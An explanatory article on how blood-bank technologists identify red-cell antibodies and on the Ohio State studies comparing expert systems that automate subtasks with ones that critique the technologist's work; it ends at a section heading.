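# Critiquing against partial automation: the Ohio State experiments on antibody identification in blood banks

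## How blood banks identify antibodies and where technologists go wrong

Antibody identification determines which antibodies against red blood cells a patient carries, so that a hospital can choose donor blood that those antibodies will not attack. Medical technologists do it in blood banks and reference laboratories, mostly by reading patterns of plus signs and zeros on a printed sheet. In the 1990s, a group at Ohio State University used the task to study expert systems, which are computer programs that apply rules drawn from specialists. Such programs fail on some cases, and the group asked how to divide the work between technologist and program so that these failures do the least damage. In one design, the computer completed parts of the analysis at the technologist's request. In the other, the technologist did the whole analysis and the computer flagged any errors it detected.

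Red cells carry antigens, markers on the cell surface that an antibody can recognise. The A and B antigens determine a person's ABO group and the D antigen determines whether they are Rh-positive, but there are hundreds more. People do not normally make antibodies against antigens on their own cells. A patient whose cells lack an antigen can make an antibody against it, called an alloantibody, usually after a transfusion or pregnancy has brought foreign red cells into the bloodstream. According to *Antibody detection & identification* (Rahorst, 2020), a training module for hospital residents, about 1 to 3% of people have such unexpected antibodies.

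If the hospital then transfuses cells that carry the antigen, the antibody binds to them and the immune system destroys them, which is called a haemolytic transfusion reaction. The patient may develop fever, chills and dark urine, and in the worst cases dies. Bloodworks Northwest's *Antibody Identification* links antibodies against the Rh, Kell, Duffy and Kidd antigen groups to these reactions and to haemolytic disease of the newborn, in which a mother's antibodies attack her child's red cells.

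Once the technologist has identified the antibody, the blood bank can look for units that lack the antigen. How long that takes depends on the antibody. About 9% of people carry K, the main Kell antigen, so roughly nine units in ten are K-negative and can be considered for a patient with anti-K. *Antibody Identification* (Hamilton, Johnson and Rudmann, 2013), a set of teaching cases, describes a woman awaiting a knee replacement whose results point to both anti-C and anti-Fy(a). Among donors of European ancestry, 70% carry C and 66% carry Fy(a), a Duffy antigen, so about one unit in ten (0.30 × 0.34) lacks both.

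### From the screen to an answer

The technologist first determines the patient's ABO and Rh type, then screens for other antibodies by mixing the patient's serum or plasma with two or three test cells whose antigens the manufacturer has listed. The test cells come from group O donors because they lack the A and B antigens, so the ordinary antibodies against A and B don't bind to them. If another antibody binds, the cells may clump, and the technologist grades the clumping from 0 to 4+. Many antibodies bind without causing visible clumping. To detect these, the technologist uses the indirect antiglobulin test, which involves warming the mixture to body temperature and adding antihuman globulin, a reagent that links antibody-coated cells together.

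A negative screen is usually enough, since more than 99% of ABO-matched units will then prove compatible, according to *A comparison of three column agglutination tests*. After a positive screen, the technologist tests a panel, a larger set of red cells whose antigens are known. Each row of the panel sheet represents a cell and each column an antigen, with space at the end for the reactions. According to the same paper, a usable panel needs at least two cells with, and two without, each of eight important antigens. Most laboratories also mix the patient's serum with the patient's own cells. A reaction suggests an autoantibody, which targets the patient's own antigens and requires different methods.

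The technologist starts with the cells that did not react. If a cell carries an antigen and did not react with the patient's serum, the patient probably has no antibody against that antigen, and the technologist crosses it off. This inference is called a rule-out. In *Introduction to Antibody Identification*, a University of Utah lecture, Rhees works through a panel of eight cells, of which cells 1, 3, 5 and 8 react. The other four rule out everything on the sheet except anti-E and anti-Fy(a). All four reacting cells carry E, so anti-E becomes the hypothesis. Only cell 8 carries Fy(a), and it also carries E, so the panel cannot show whether the patient has anti-Fy(a) as well. Rhees then uses a cell from another panel that carries Fy(a) but not E. It does not react, which rules out anti-Fy(a).

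The last step is to type the patient's own red cells for the suspected antigen. An Australian hospital study, *A Retrospective Cohort Study of Red Cell Alloimmunisation*, describes the usual sequence as three screening cells, a panel of 11, then a check that the patient's cells lack the antigen. If they carry it, an alloantibody against it is implausible and the technologist has to reconsider the identification. But a patient who lacks the antigen doesn't necessarily have the antibody. By the donor figures above, a third of people of European ancestry lack Fy(a), and hardly any of them have anti-Fy(a).

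A quicker way to read a panel is to look for an antigen whose column matches the reactions exactly. NSCC's *Antibody Identification (Matching or Exclusion)* teaches both methods and warns that matching can find only one antibody. In practice, technologists mix the two, forming a hunch from the screening cells and then testing it with rule-outs.

### Double doses, weak antibodies and masking

Technologists rule out antibodies on the assumption that an antibody will react with any cell that carries its antigen, which is sometimes false. Many antigens come in pairs, such as Fy(a) and Fy(b). A person inherits a Duffy gene from each parent, and each gene usually produces one or the other. Someone with two Fy(a) genes has a double dose of Fy(a) on every red cell, while someone with one of each has a single dose of both. Single-dose cells have fewer places for the antibody to bind, so they clump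 less. In the knee-replacement case, the cells with a double dose of Fy(a) and no C react at 2+, and the one cell with a single dose of Fy(a) and no C reacts at 1+. With a weaker antibody, the double-dose cells would perhaps have reacted at 1+ and the single-dose cell not at all. A technologist who then used the single-dose cell to rule out anti-Fy(a) would have eliminated an antibody that the patient has.

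For this reason laboratories write the dose into their protocols. The protocol that Hamilton and colleagues print requires a double-dose cell for the first rule-out of twelve antibodies (those against C, c, E, e, M, N, S, s and the paired Duffy and Kidd antigens). Any antigen-positive cell will do for the others, including anti-K, probably because double-dose K cells are scarce. If 9% of people carry K, simple inheritance arithmetic gives about one person in 500 with a double dose, too few to stock panels with. In the Ohio State group's teaching program, the Transfusion Medicine Tutor (TMT), a student who ruled out anti-s on a single-dose cell read that such a cell may show no reaction even when the antibody is present (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993, *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science*).

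In Rhees's panel, cell 4 carries a single dose of E and did not react, a result the lecture passes over quickly. A technologist who ignored dose would have used that cell to rule out anti-E, the correct answer. The mistake would at least have been detectable, because anti-Fy(a) alone leaves three of the four reactions unexplained. However, dose does not neatly explain why cell 4 failed to react, because three other single-dose cells reacted as strongly as the double-dose one.

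The protocol in Hamilton and colleagues cautions that a weak antibody may fail to react with some antigen-positive cells. No fixed rule about doses removes that risk, even one that requires double-dose cells.

Masking is the opposite difficulty. One antibody's reactions hide another antibody because every cell that could reveal the second already reacts with the first. Technologists rule out antibodies using cells that don't react, and a patient with two or three antibodies may leave few of them. The knee-replacement patient's serum reacted with seven of the eleven cells. To separate the antibodies, the technologist repeated the panel with cells that the manufacturer had treated with ficin, an enzyme that destroys Fy(a) and strengthens reactions with C. The three cells that had Fy(a) but no C stopped reacting, and the four cells with C now reacted at 4+.

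### A panel with two answers

A smaller example shows how much a technologist can infer from reactions alone. Suppose only cells 2 and 4 of a six-cell panel react. Both carry Fy(a), only cell 2 carries K, and only cell 4 carries E.

| Cell | Fy(a) | K | E | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | + | + | 0 | + |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | + | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
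| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cells that did not react carry none of the three antigens, so they rule out none of the corresponding antibodies. Anti-Fy(a) alone explains both reactions, but so do anti-K and anti-E together, with anti-K reacting with cell 2 and anti-E with cell 4. Anti-Fy(a) could also be masking anti-K, anti-E or both. There are eight possible combinations of the three antibodies, including none at all, and five of them produce exactly the reactions in the table.

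Most technologists would start from anti-Fy(a), since one antibody is a simpler explanation than two. Then they type the patient. If the patient's own cells carry Fy(a), anti-Fy(a) is implausible, whether alone or in the three combinations that include it, which leaves only anti-K with anti-E. If the patient's cells lack Fy(a), all five possibilities remain, and the technologist needs to test three more cells: one with a double dose of Fy(a) but no K or E, one with only K of the three antigens, and one with only E. Each possibility gives a different pattern on those three cells.

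Researchers in artificial intelligence call this kind of reasoning abduction, the search for the best explanation of a set of data. Smith, Obradovich and colleagues (1998), in *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system*, describe antibody identification as a classic case of it, with masking and noisy data. Johnson and Smith (1991), in *A Framework for Opportunistic Abductive Strategies*, list four criteria for the best explanation: how much of the data it covers, how plausible it is, whether it is consistent, and whether it is parsimonious. Parsimony can mean two things, and the difference matters on the six-cell panel. If it means using the fewest antibodies, anti-Fy(a) is the better answer. If it means that no part of the answer is unnecessary, anti-K with anti-E also qualifies, because dropping either one leaves a reaction unexplained.

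### Three positive, three negative

Before anyone acts on a hypothesis that fits the results, many laboratories ask for three cells that carry the antigen and react, and three that lack it and do not react.

The rule is based on the probability that reactions match an antigen by chance. Suppose three of six cells have the antigen, and three of the six react for some unrelated reason. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 possible sets of three reacting cells, and only one matches the antigen-positive cells exactly. The probability of a perfect match by chance is therefore 1 in 20, or 0.05, the conventional threshold of statistical significance. With *a* positive and *b* negative cells, the probability is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose *a* cells from *a* + *b*. Two positive and two negative cells give 1 in 6. The six-cell panel above has two reacting cells with Fy(a) and four nonreacting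 cells without it, which gives 1 in 15, or 0.067, just above the 0.05 threshold. One more reacting cell with Fy(a) would lower the probability to 1 in 35.

Rhees tells students that the rule means a 95% chance that the identification is correct, which is a common misreading. The 0.05 is the probability of such a match if the reactions had nothing to do with the antigen. The probability that the identification is correct also depends on how likely the antibody was to begin with and on what else could explain the reactions. If a patient's own cells carry Fy(a), a perfect three-and-three match for anti-Fy(a) still has a p-value of 0.05, but the identification is almost certainly wrong. A panel sheet also lists around twenty antigens, so an accidental match in at least one column is more likely than in a single column chosen in advance.

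Leaving out cells that don't fit the pattern also makes the probability look too low. For anti-E, Rhees counts four positive cells and three negative ones but omits cell 4, which carries E and did not react. The probability for those seven cells is 1 in 35, or 0.029. If cell 4 is included, the chance that four random reactions all fall on the five cells with E is 5 in 70, or 0.071.

The rule still helps guard against a hasty match with little effort, so long as the technologist also uses rule-outs and types the patient, because errors in these checks have different causes.

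### What technologists and students got wrong

The Ohio State group began by watching people do the task without computer help. *An empirical evaluation of the performance of antibody identification tasks* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, *Transfusion*, 1991) reports four studies of technologists and students. Both students and practising technologists made significant numbers of errors. The safest workers gathered converging evidence, meaning several independent checks on the same conclusion. According to the paper, this habit protected them from both common but fallible rules of thumb and simple slips.

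*Procedural errors in antibody identification* (Strohm, Smith and colleagues, 1991) reports a year-long prospective study in a working laboratory, which separated failures to follow protocol from wrong identifications. The 16 technologists made 41 errors in 1,057 cases (3.88%). All 41 were failures to follow protocol, and the technologists misidentified no antibodies. In 25 of the errors, they chose the wrong cells for ruling out further antibodies. The other 16 were slips and clerical mistakes.

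With no wrong answers in 1,057 cases, the true rate of wrong answers in that laboratory was probably below about 0.3%, on the usual 95% calculation. But a bad rule-out does harm only if the patient has the antibody that the technologist dismissed, and few patients have even one. In most of those 25 workups, the patient presumably did not have the antibody in question. The reviewers would probably also have missed an antibody too weak to react with any of the cells on the sheet. Routine work also contains many easy cases, so the yearly rate is a poor measure of performance on the hard ones.

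The group saw much more trouble on hard cases. Strohm and colleagues note that both students and technologists sometimes missed an antibody or named the wrong one in experiments. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* (2020), a 1990s paper that its journal reissued online, traces serious difficulties among students and laboratory staff to weak antibodies and to several antibodies at once, the two situations in which simple rule-outs fail. Miller and colleagues mention cases that had misled practising technologists into answers so improbable that one expert called them "unicorns". A technologist who concludes that an Rh-negative patient has anti-C alone, for example, ought to recheck the data.

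The group also studied the reasoning behind such errors. *Coping with the Complexities of Multiple-Solution Problems* (Smith, Galdes and colleagues, 1991), published in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, is one of a series of background studies on how experts think and what students misunderstand. Miller and colleagues concluded from these studies that textbooks on antibody identification do not document many parts of expert reasoning. Anyone who wanted to put that reasoning into a program had to observe it first.

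Galdes and Smith (1990), in *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied two expert tutors and ten students who were finishing their first course in blood banking. Each student solved the same five cases on paper over two to three hours, while a tutor in another room watched the worksheet by video and could press a button to interrupt. The researchers then analysed one tutor's sessions with five students on four cases. They counted 207 moments when she seemed to consider raising a topic, about ten per student per case. Some of these involved no visible mistake. The tutor did not take a correct action as proof of understanding, and she would ask a student for the goal behind a correct step.

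That caution matters for any program that checks people's work by monitoring their actions. Basic errors were also common. The instructor of two classes that used TMT was surprised by how many students made mistakes when using non-reacting cells to rule out antibodies.

Evidence from outside Ohio State includes *The 1990 Comprehensive Blood Bank Surveys of the College of American Pathologists* (Cooper, Walker and colleagues, 1993), which reports results on test samples that the College sent to laboratories. Laboratories performed well overall, as in earlier years, but kept reporting antibodies that were not in the serum. This error is less dangerous than missing an antibody, but it can lead a blood bank to search for special units that the patient does not need.

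Strohm and colleagues proposed three remedies: computer aids to detect rule-out errors and missing test results, a prompt review of each workup before transfusion, and better panel layouts. *Alloantibody Identification*, a December 2024 review, still recommends a step-by-step flow chart, partly to reduce trivial errors.

### Expert systems with incomplete knowledge

A computer can apply a rule-out protocol without tiring, so the task seems well suited to automation. Researchers at Ohio State tried to automate it in the 1980s with RED, a program that took a patient's panel results and assembled the set of antibodies that best explained them. Johnson and Smith use RED as their example of a system with one fixed method. They explain that such systems are brittle because they can use only the kinds of knowledge they were designed for and respond well only in a limited range of situations.

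A program could work through the six-cell panel by picking a reaction, adding an antibody to explain it, working out what else that antibody explains, and repeating until every reaction is explained, using as few antibodies as possible. Its answer would be anti-Fy(a). If its designers had left out the rule that patients seldom make alloantibodies against their own antigens, it would give the same answer for a patient whose cells carry Fy(a), and its output would look no different from a correct answer.

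*RedSoar* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 1991) describes a successor that could use various problem-solving strategies and was to serve as the basis for a tutoring program. More strategies let a program handle a wider range of cases, but they do not make its knowledge complete. A weak antibody can still make any strategy fail if it relies on nonreacting cells to rule antibodies out.

This tendency of expert systems to fail on cases that their knowledge does not cover is called brittleness. A case is covered if the system's knowledge handles it fully, and uncovered if the system handles it wrongly or only in part. Designers can add rules to cover more cases, but they cannot easily find out in advance which cases remain uncovered, and a technologist at the bench knows even less about this. That is why there is interest in keeping a person working on the problem.

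*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020; first printed in 1996) describes the two roles for the computer that the Ohio State experiments compared. In partial automation, the computer completes some subtasks, such as the rule-outs, and the person does the rest. A critiquing system, or critic, leaves the work to the person and responds to errors it detects. The group's program, the Antibody IDentification Assistant (AIDA), could critique a technologist's markings as they appeared on the screen.

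Both designs can use the same rules, including the same faulty ones. Suppose the patient's anti-Fy(a) is so weak that even a double-dose cell doesn't clump. A partially automated system crosses off anti-Fy(a) itself, and the technologist sees a sheet with the mark already on it. With a critic, the technologist has to make the mark and looks at the cell to do so. The critic won't flag the mark, because it is correct by the critic's rules. The only protection is that the technologist may notice something odd about the reactions while making the mark.

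## The pilot study: a computer that does subtasks against one that checks them

Guerlain and colleagues tested whether that protection amounts to much in practice in a small pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists, published in *Immunohematology* in September 1996 (volume 12, issue 3). One version of the program completed subtasks on request, and the other critiqued the technologists' work. The researchers report that the first version "induced a 29 percent increase in errors" relative to the second.

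Certified technologists were a sensible choice of participants. People can make up for a gap in a program's rules only if they have the missing knowledge, and working technologists usually have more of it than students. The group had also found earlier that practising technologists make many errors on hard cases, so either version had room to help. Guerlain and colleagues wanted to know how well each version kept technologists "in the loop", meaning that they applied their own expertise and judgment while using the computer as a tool.

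### What each version left to the technologist

A conventional expert system takes in a description of a problem and produces a solution. In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, Irandoust (2006) says that such systems are brittle and that they create a "decision burden problem", in which users must accept or reject a solution that they had no part in working out and may not fully understand. Irandoust argues that in principle a critic addresses both problems, since it can work with limited knowledge and the user keeps control of the decision.

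The subtask version in the pilot was less than a full expert system, because technologists chose which parts of the analysis, if any, to ask for help with. Someone who never asked was in effect working unaided, while someone who asked for all the help on offer came close to using a conventional expert system. The 29 percent figure may therefore average over people who used the function very differently. Within any subtask they did hand over, though, technologists faced a smaller version of Irandoust's decision burden, since they had to decide whether to believe the computer's conclusions.

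Unlike the subtask version, the critic needs access to the technologist's reasoning, because it cannot check rule-outs that someone makes in their head or on paper. In TMT, students mark their intermediate conclusions on the screen in colour, grading each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed. Miller and colleagues explain that this makes certain errors easy for the computer to detect. It also requires the student to commit to a view on each antibody.

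TMT also offered a milder form of help, a Show Interpretation button that displays the computer's reading of the test result. In Miller and colleagues' example, one screening cell reacts as soon as the technologist mixes and spins the sample, and another reacts only in the antiglobulin test. The program marks anti-Le(a) as likely because it explains the first reaction, and anti-Fy(a) because it explains the second. Students can press the button at any time, but they are instructed to interpret the result themselves first. The computer then puts arrows only under antigens for which the student has not drawn the right conclusion.

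A student who follows those instructions already has an opinion when the computer's reading appears, so the student can see when the two disagree. Technologists who ask a computer to complete a subtask before they have tried it have nothing to compare the result with unless they do the work themselves, which would use up the time the computer had saved.

### One rule-out, done both ways

Rule-outs are a natural subtask to give a computer because they are repetitive and follow a written protocol. On the first panel for the knee-replacement patient, four of the eleven cells did not react. With around twenty antigens on the sheet, that makes about 80 entries, which a computer can check all at once.

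There is a good case for letting the computer do the subtasks, because a program that applied the laboratory's protocol consistently would have avoided most of the errors that Strohm and colleagues found in routine work.

However, the program has to apply a particular rule-out protocol, and laboratories use different ones. *Approach to the Antibody Panel*, a course guide, accepts one nonreacting double-dose cell as enough to rule out an antibody. It says some centres insist on two, which gives more confidence but often means testing more cells. A program that rules out antibodies after one cell would lower the standard in a laboratory that requires two, and this might not be obvious from the finished sheet. Technologists who do their own rule-outs would presumably keep to the rule they were trained on.

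A missing exception does more harm. The pilot's abstract doesn't describe its cases, so the knee-replacement patient, who has anti-C and anti-Fy(a), can serve as an example. On the ficin-treated panel, only the four cells with C reacted. Three of the seven cells that didn't react carry Fy(a), two of them in a double dose. Suppose a program has the ordinary rule-out protocol but no rule that ficin destroys Fy(a). If the technologist asks it to do the rule-outs on this panel, it will cross off anti-Fy(a), which the patient has.

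Most of the later checks support the mistake. Anti-C alone explains all four reactions on the ficin panel. C matches the reactions perfectly, which has a 1 in 330 probability of happening by chance, so the answer easily passes the three-and-three rule. If the patient's own cells lack C, as they should, typing them also supports the answer. Nobody has a reason to type them for Fy(a), since it is already crossed out on the sheet.

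The panel with untreated cells contradicts the answer, because three cells without C reacted there and anti-C cannot explain those reactions. A technologist who looks back at that sheet should notice, but one who does not will send the blood bank to look for C-negative units. About two-thirds of those units carry Fy(a), going by donor figures for people of European ancestry. Many laboratories would still catch the error before the transfusion by testing the patient's plasma against cells from the chosen unit, but they would have lost time and would have to start again.

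If the same faulty program acts as a critic, the technologist does the rule-outs on the ficin panel. They are unlikely to rule out anti-Fy(a), since the usual reason to run a ficin panel on such a patient is to remove the reactions anti-Fy(a) causes. The technologist applies the rule that the program lacks, so the gap in the program does no damage.

This depends on the technologist remembering the rule. If they cross off anti-Fy(a) by mistake, the program will not flag it, and they are no better off than without a computer. A critic designed to point out missed rule-outs would also wrongly prompt them to cross off anti-Fy(a), and they would have to overrule it. The critic therefore has an advantage on uncovered cases only when the technologist knows what the program lacks; otherwise, both versions lead to the same wrong answer.

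TMT did have a rule about enzymes, and a student who used an enzyme-treated panel to rule out anti-Fy(a) immediately received an instructional message. TMT would cover the same patient and panel, but the imaginary program would not, so nobody can call a case brittle without knowing which rules the program contains.

The word "induced" in the pilot's abstract implies that, as in the ficin example, the computer drew a wrong conclusion, the technologist accepted it, and it shaped the final answer. Guerlain and colleagues do not describe such a sequence in the abstract, or mention whether they kept computer logs or recorded the technologists thinking aloud. Logs would be the better evidence. The computer very probably contributed to the error if a technologist asked for the rule-outs, received a wrong one and then gave an answer that lacked the dismissed antibody, but it did not contribute if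 the technologist gave the same answer without asking for anything.

### What the 29 percent measures

The abstract also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. In ordinary usage, an increase of 29 percent means 29 percent more errors than with the critiquing design. But researchers who compare error rates sometimes write "percent" when they mean percentage points, so the error rate may have risen by 29 points instead. The phrase "relative to the design that critiqued technologists" only identifies the comparison, so it doesn't rule out either reading.

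The difference is large. To illustrate each reading, suppose that 16 technologists used each version and solved three cases each, for a total of 48 answers per version, and that those with the critic got 17 wrong. These numbers are invented, because the abstract doesn't include the number of cases or how the technologists were divided between the versions.

| Reading of "29 percent" | Wrong answers with the critic | Wrong answers with the subtask version | p-value |
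|---|---|---|---|
| Relative increase | 17 of 48 (35%) | 22 of 48 (46%) | about 0.30 |
| Percentage points | 17 of 48 (35%) | 31 of 48 (65%) | about 0.004 |

If the reported difference is relative, the two versions differ by five wrong answers, which could easily be due to chance. If it is in percentage points, the subtask version produced nearly twice as many wrong answers as the checking version. Both p-values come from a standard comparison of two proportions that treats all 96 answers as independent. They are probably too low, since a technologist who gets one hard case wrong is more likely to get another wrong.

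The counts could be even smaller. If the two versions produced equal numbers of answers, the smallest error counts that give a relative increase of 29 percent are nine against seven. With one case and 16 technologists per version, that difference has a p-value of 0.72. A gap in percentage points on a single case would also be hard to establish with so few people. Ten wrong answers out of 16 against five out of 16 is a gap of 31 points, with a p-value of about 0.16.

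It is also unclear whether Guerlain and colleagues counted wrong final answers, failures to follow protocol, or both. If the pilot's errors were wrong final answers, the 29 percent bears directly on patient safety. If they included poor rule-outs and similar lapses, the figure is harder to interpret. The computer could do the rule-outs in the subtask version, which gave technologists fewer opportunities for such lapses, so a higher count with that version would be more surprising. A count of lapses would also depend on whether the researchers included wrong marks that technologists corrected after reading the critic's message.

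The last uncertainty is which cases the figure includes. The subtask version should do well on cases that the program's rules fully cover, because its marks are right, and badly on the rest. An average over both kinds could hide most of what the study was about. In the invented example, the relative reading gives five additional wrong answers among 48. If all five came from one uncovered case, the number of technologists who got it wrong might have risen from 6 of 16 to 11 of 16. The relative reading is therefore as compatible with a severe effect on the cases that matter most as with a small effect spread over all of them.

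### Did the automation add errors or did the critic remove them?

The 29 percent comes from comparing two kinds of computer help, and Guerlain and colleagues mention no unaided group in the abstract. The figure alone therefore does not show that the subtask version induced errors, since an induced error is one that the person would probably not have made without the aid.

On the relative reading, the invented example has 17 wrong answers with the critic and 22 with the subtask version. If technologists without a computer would also have made 22 errors, the subtask version did no harm overall and the critic prevented five errors. If they would have made 17, the critic did not help and the subtask version added five. If they would have made 27, both versions helped and the critic helped more. The difference is 29 percent in all three cases, but "induced" is strictly accurate only if technologists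 would have made 17 errors unaided.

The group's later work makes it likely that the critic accounts for part of the gap. In October 1995, almost a year before the pilot appeared in print, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) reported in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* that technologists with a critiquing system misidentified significantly fewer antibodies than technologists with no decision support. If the pilot's critic was similarly effective, the two versions would have differed even if the automated subtasks had done no harm. The 1995 evaluation had no group with automated subtasks, so it could not repeat the pilot's comparison.

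The two versions also differed in more than one respect. The subtask version did some of the work, and the abstract gives no sign that it checked the rest, whereas the critic only checked the technologist's work. A technologist using the subtask version could make an ordinary slip in a part of the analysis that the computer had not done, such as misreading a typing result, and nothing would catch it. The critic might have flagged the same slip. Such slips would raise the error count for the subtask version even if the computer's knowledge was sound and no technologist trusted it too much.

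A cleaner experiment would have had four groups: no aid, subtasks on request, critiques only, and subtasks on request with critiques of whatever the technologist did. With 32 technologists, each group would have had eight people, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Calling the work a pilot suggests that the authors understood its limits. Researchers often run pilots to find out whether a comparison is worth a larger study and whether participants can use the software.

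Even a precise estimate from the test cases would not carry over directly to a working laboratory, because hard cases come up much less often at the bench than in the experiment. If each of the pilot's 32 technologists had solved ten cases as easy as the routine ones that Strohm and colleagues reviewed, the researchers would have expected at most one wrong answer among all 320. To compare two versions on wrong answers, a study that small needs cases that often mislead people, and hard cases are also the right place to look for the effects of brittleness. But the pilot doesn't estimate how often a technologist with the subtask version would meet a case the automation didn't cover in a year of ordinary work, or how many errors the same automation would prevent on all the others.

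## How the Antibody Identification Assistant checks a technologist's reasoning

The Ohio State group followed the pilot with a fuller critic, AIDA, although the pilot was published only after AIDA's first evaluation. AIDA checked rule-outs as the technologist marked them and looked for any the technologist had missed. It also checked for skipped steps and for final answers that did not fit the results or that named antibodies few patients would have.

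### The workspace

Miller and colleagues describe the workspace in TMT, the teaching version that the group derived from AIDA, so AIDA's own screens may have differed in detail. TMT ran on a Macintosh II with three screens. The left screen had a menu that offered the patient's history, ABO and Rh typing, the screening cells, full panels under several test conditions, and typing of the patient's cells for particular antigens. Users decided what to test next, in any order, and the result appeared on the centre screen. The right screen showed the computer's messages, which users could read with the test result still in view.

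The user highlighted cells on the result sheet with coloured markers and graded each antibody from "ruled out" to "confirmed". Technologists who work on paper make similar notes with slashes and circles. The computer marks were useful to the user whether or not the computer read them. They carried over from one test result to the next, and a student in one of the first classes to use TMT liked not having to write "could be" beside an antibody.

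The grade "unlikely" suits antibodies against rare antigens. According to NSCC, technologists do not routinely exclude anti-Cw, anti-V, anti-Kp(a), anti-Js(a) or anti-Lu(a). They consider one of these only if a cell with the antigen reacts and nothing else explains the reaction. Many panels have few or no cells with these antigens, so technologists often could not satisfy a program that required them to rule out every antibody.

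The computer therefore received a running record of the tests the technologist had ordered and the conclusions they had drawn, without the technologist having to enter either separately. TMT's message about a bad rule-out names the cell the student used, so a mark evidently recorded the evidence as well as the conclusion.

### Five kinds of error

Irandoust says a critic needs a model of expert performance, a model of the errors to look for, a way to detect those errors and a way to tell the user about them. The Ohio State group based both models on its studies of people at work. Smith and colleagues say they based TMT on an analysis of both successful performances and ones that led to errors.

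An error of commission is a wrong inference, most often a bad rule-out. The program uses the mark, the cell it is based on and the kind of test to check whether the rule-out protocol allows the inference. If not, a message appears at once. TMT's message about ruling out anti-s on a single-dose cell names the cell and both antigens it carries, s and its partner S, and warns about dose. The wording is cautious, calling the rule-out "risky" and "not usually a good idea". A technologist who has a reason to make an exception can see the basis for the objection.

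An error of omission is a missing inference, such as failing to rule out anti-K when a nonreacting cell carries K. To find omissions, the program has to apply the protocol to every nonreacting cell and compare the result with the technologist's marks. It also has to wait before flagging an unmarked antibody, because the technologist may not have reached it yet. Omissions are less dangerous than bad rule-outs, but they leave too many candidates on the sheet. The technologist may then run unnecessary tests or report an antibody that the patient does not have.

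When the technologist gives a final answer, the program also checks whether they have completed the protocol by dealing with the remaining antibodies, typing the patient's own cells for the suspected antigen, and meeting the three-and-three rule. A correct answer can fail this check if any of these steps is missing.

An answer is inconsistent with the data if it leaves some result unexplained. The simplest cases are a cell that reacted but carries none of the antigens that the named antibodies target, and a cell that carries a double dose of one of those antigens but did not react. An answer can also be possible but fit the data poorly. Miller and colleagues give the example of anti-K as the explanation for strong reactions that appear only at immediate spin, the stage just after the technologist mixes and spins the sample. Anti-K normally shows up in the antiglobulin test, so these reactions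 would be very surprising if anti-K were the answer.

An answer can fit the test results perfectly and still be inconsistent with prior probability, because few patients have that antibody. One example is the "unicorn" of anti-C alone in an Rh-negative patient. It is rare probably because most red cells that carry C also carry D, so an Rh-negative person exposed to C through transfusion or pregnancy is usually exposed to D as well. Since rare antibodies do exist, the appropriate message advises the technologist to go back and recheck.

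The last two checks correspond to the two factors in Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given the data is proportional to

P(data | answer) × P(answer).

Miller and colleagues describe both factors in words, without numbers. To find the best answer, a program would have to compare this product across all possible answers, and 20 antibodies give 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. A critic only has to check the technologist's answer, and can object if either factor is very small.

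The following outline of the checks is simplified from the group's descriptions, not from its code. An antibody is "open" if the technologist has marked it neither "ruled out" nor "unlikely".

When a technologist uses a test cell to rule out an antibody, the Antibody Identification Assistant flags the mark as an error of commission if the cell reacted, lacks the corresponding antigen, has too small a dose of it, or comes from a test in which that antibody does not react.

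When the technologist finishes with a set of results, the Antibody Identification Assistant checks for omissions. It flags each antibody that is still open even though at least one cell meets all the conditions for ruling it out.

When the technologist gives a final answer A:
    PROTOCOL     If an antibody outside A is still open, or the patient's
                 cells still need typing, or an antibody in A does not
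                 meet the three-and-three rule, flag the missing step.
    DATA         If a reacting cell has no antigen that A targets, or a
                 nonreacting cell has a double dose of one, flag the cell.
    PROBABILITY  If patients like this one rarely have A, advise a recheck.
```

### "Anti-Fy(a) alone" on the six-cell panel

Suppose a technologist gives anti-Fy(a) alone as the final answer for the six-cell panel, where cell 2 (with Fy(a) and K) and cell 4 (with Fy(a) and E) react.

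Four of the five checks find nothing wrong. The technologist has made no rule-outs, so none are wrong, and has missed none, because the four nonreacting cells carry none of the three antigens. Anti-Fy(a) explains both reactions and all four negative results, and is common enough to be plausible.

The protocol check flags three problems. Anti-K and anti-E have not been ruled out, nobody has typed the patient for Fy(a), and only two reacting cells carry Fy(a), while the rule requires three. If the technologist responded to the first problem by crossing off anti-K on the grounds that one antibody explains the data, the commission check would flag the mark, since no nonreacting cell carries K.

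A critic that worked out its own solution and compared it with the technologist's could easily miss all this. If it chose the answer with the fewest antibodies, it would reach anti-Fy(a), find no difference and display nothing. Irandoust warns that comparing solutions confuses users when several are valid. On this panel the comparison could also falsely reassure the technologist, because five combinations of antibodies fit the reactions.

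The next step is to type the patient. If the patient's cells carry Fy(a), the probability check flags an answer of anti-Fy(a), because patients rarely make alloantibodies against their own antigens. One could also count the typing result as data that contradict the answer, and the message would be much the same.

If the patient's cells lack Fy(a), the technologist tests three extra cells to separate the remaining possibilities. Cell 7 has only Fy(a), in a double dose, cell 8 has only K, and cell 9 has only E. If cell 7 reacts and the other two do not, the technologist can rule out anti-K and anti-E, provided cell 9 has a double dose of E, as the protocol of Hamilton and colleagues requires. Three reacting cells then carry Fy(a) and six nonreacting cells lack it, a match that has a 1 in 84 probability of happening by chance. Every check passes.

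If cells 8 and 9 react and cell 7 does not, the patient has anti-K and anti-E. A technologist who still answered anti-Fy(a) would now get messages from several checks at once.

| Check on "anti-Fy(a) alone" | Six cells only | Patient's cells carry Fy(a) | Patient lacks Fy(a), only cell 7 reacts | Patient lacks Fy(a), cells 8 and 9 react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
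| Omission | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag: cell 7 rules out anti-Fy(a) |
| Protocol | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Data | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag: cells 7, 8 and 9 |
| Probability | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |

### Monitoring without getting in the way

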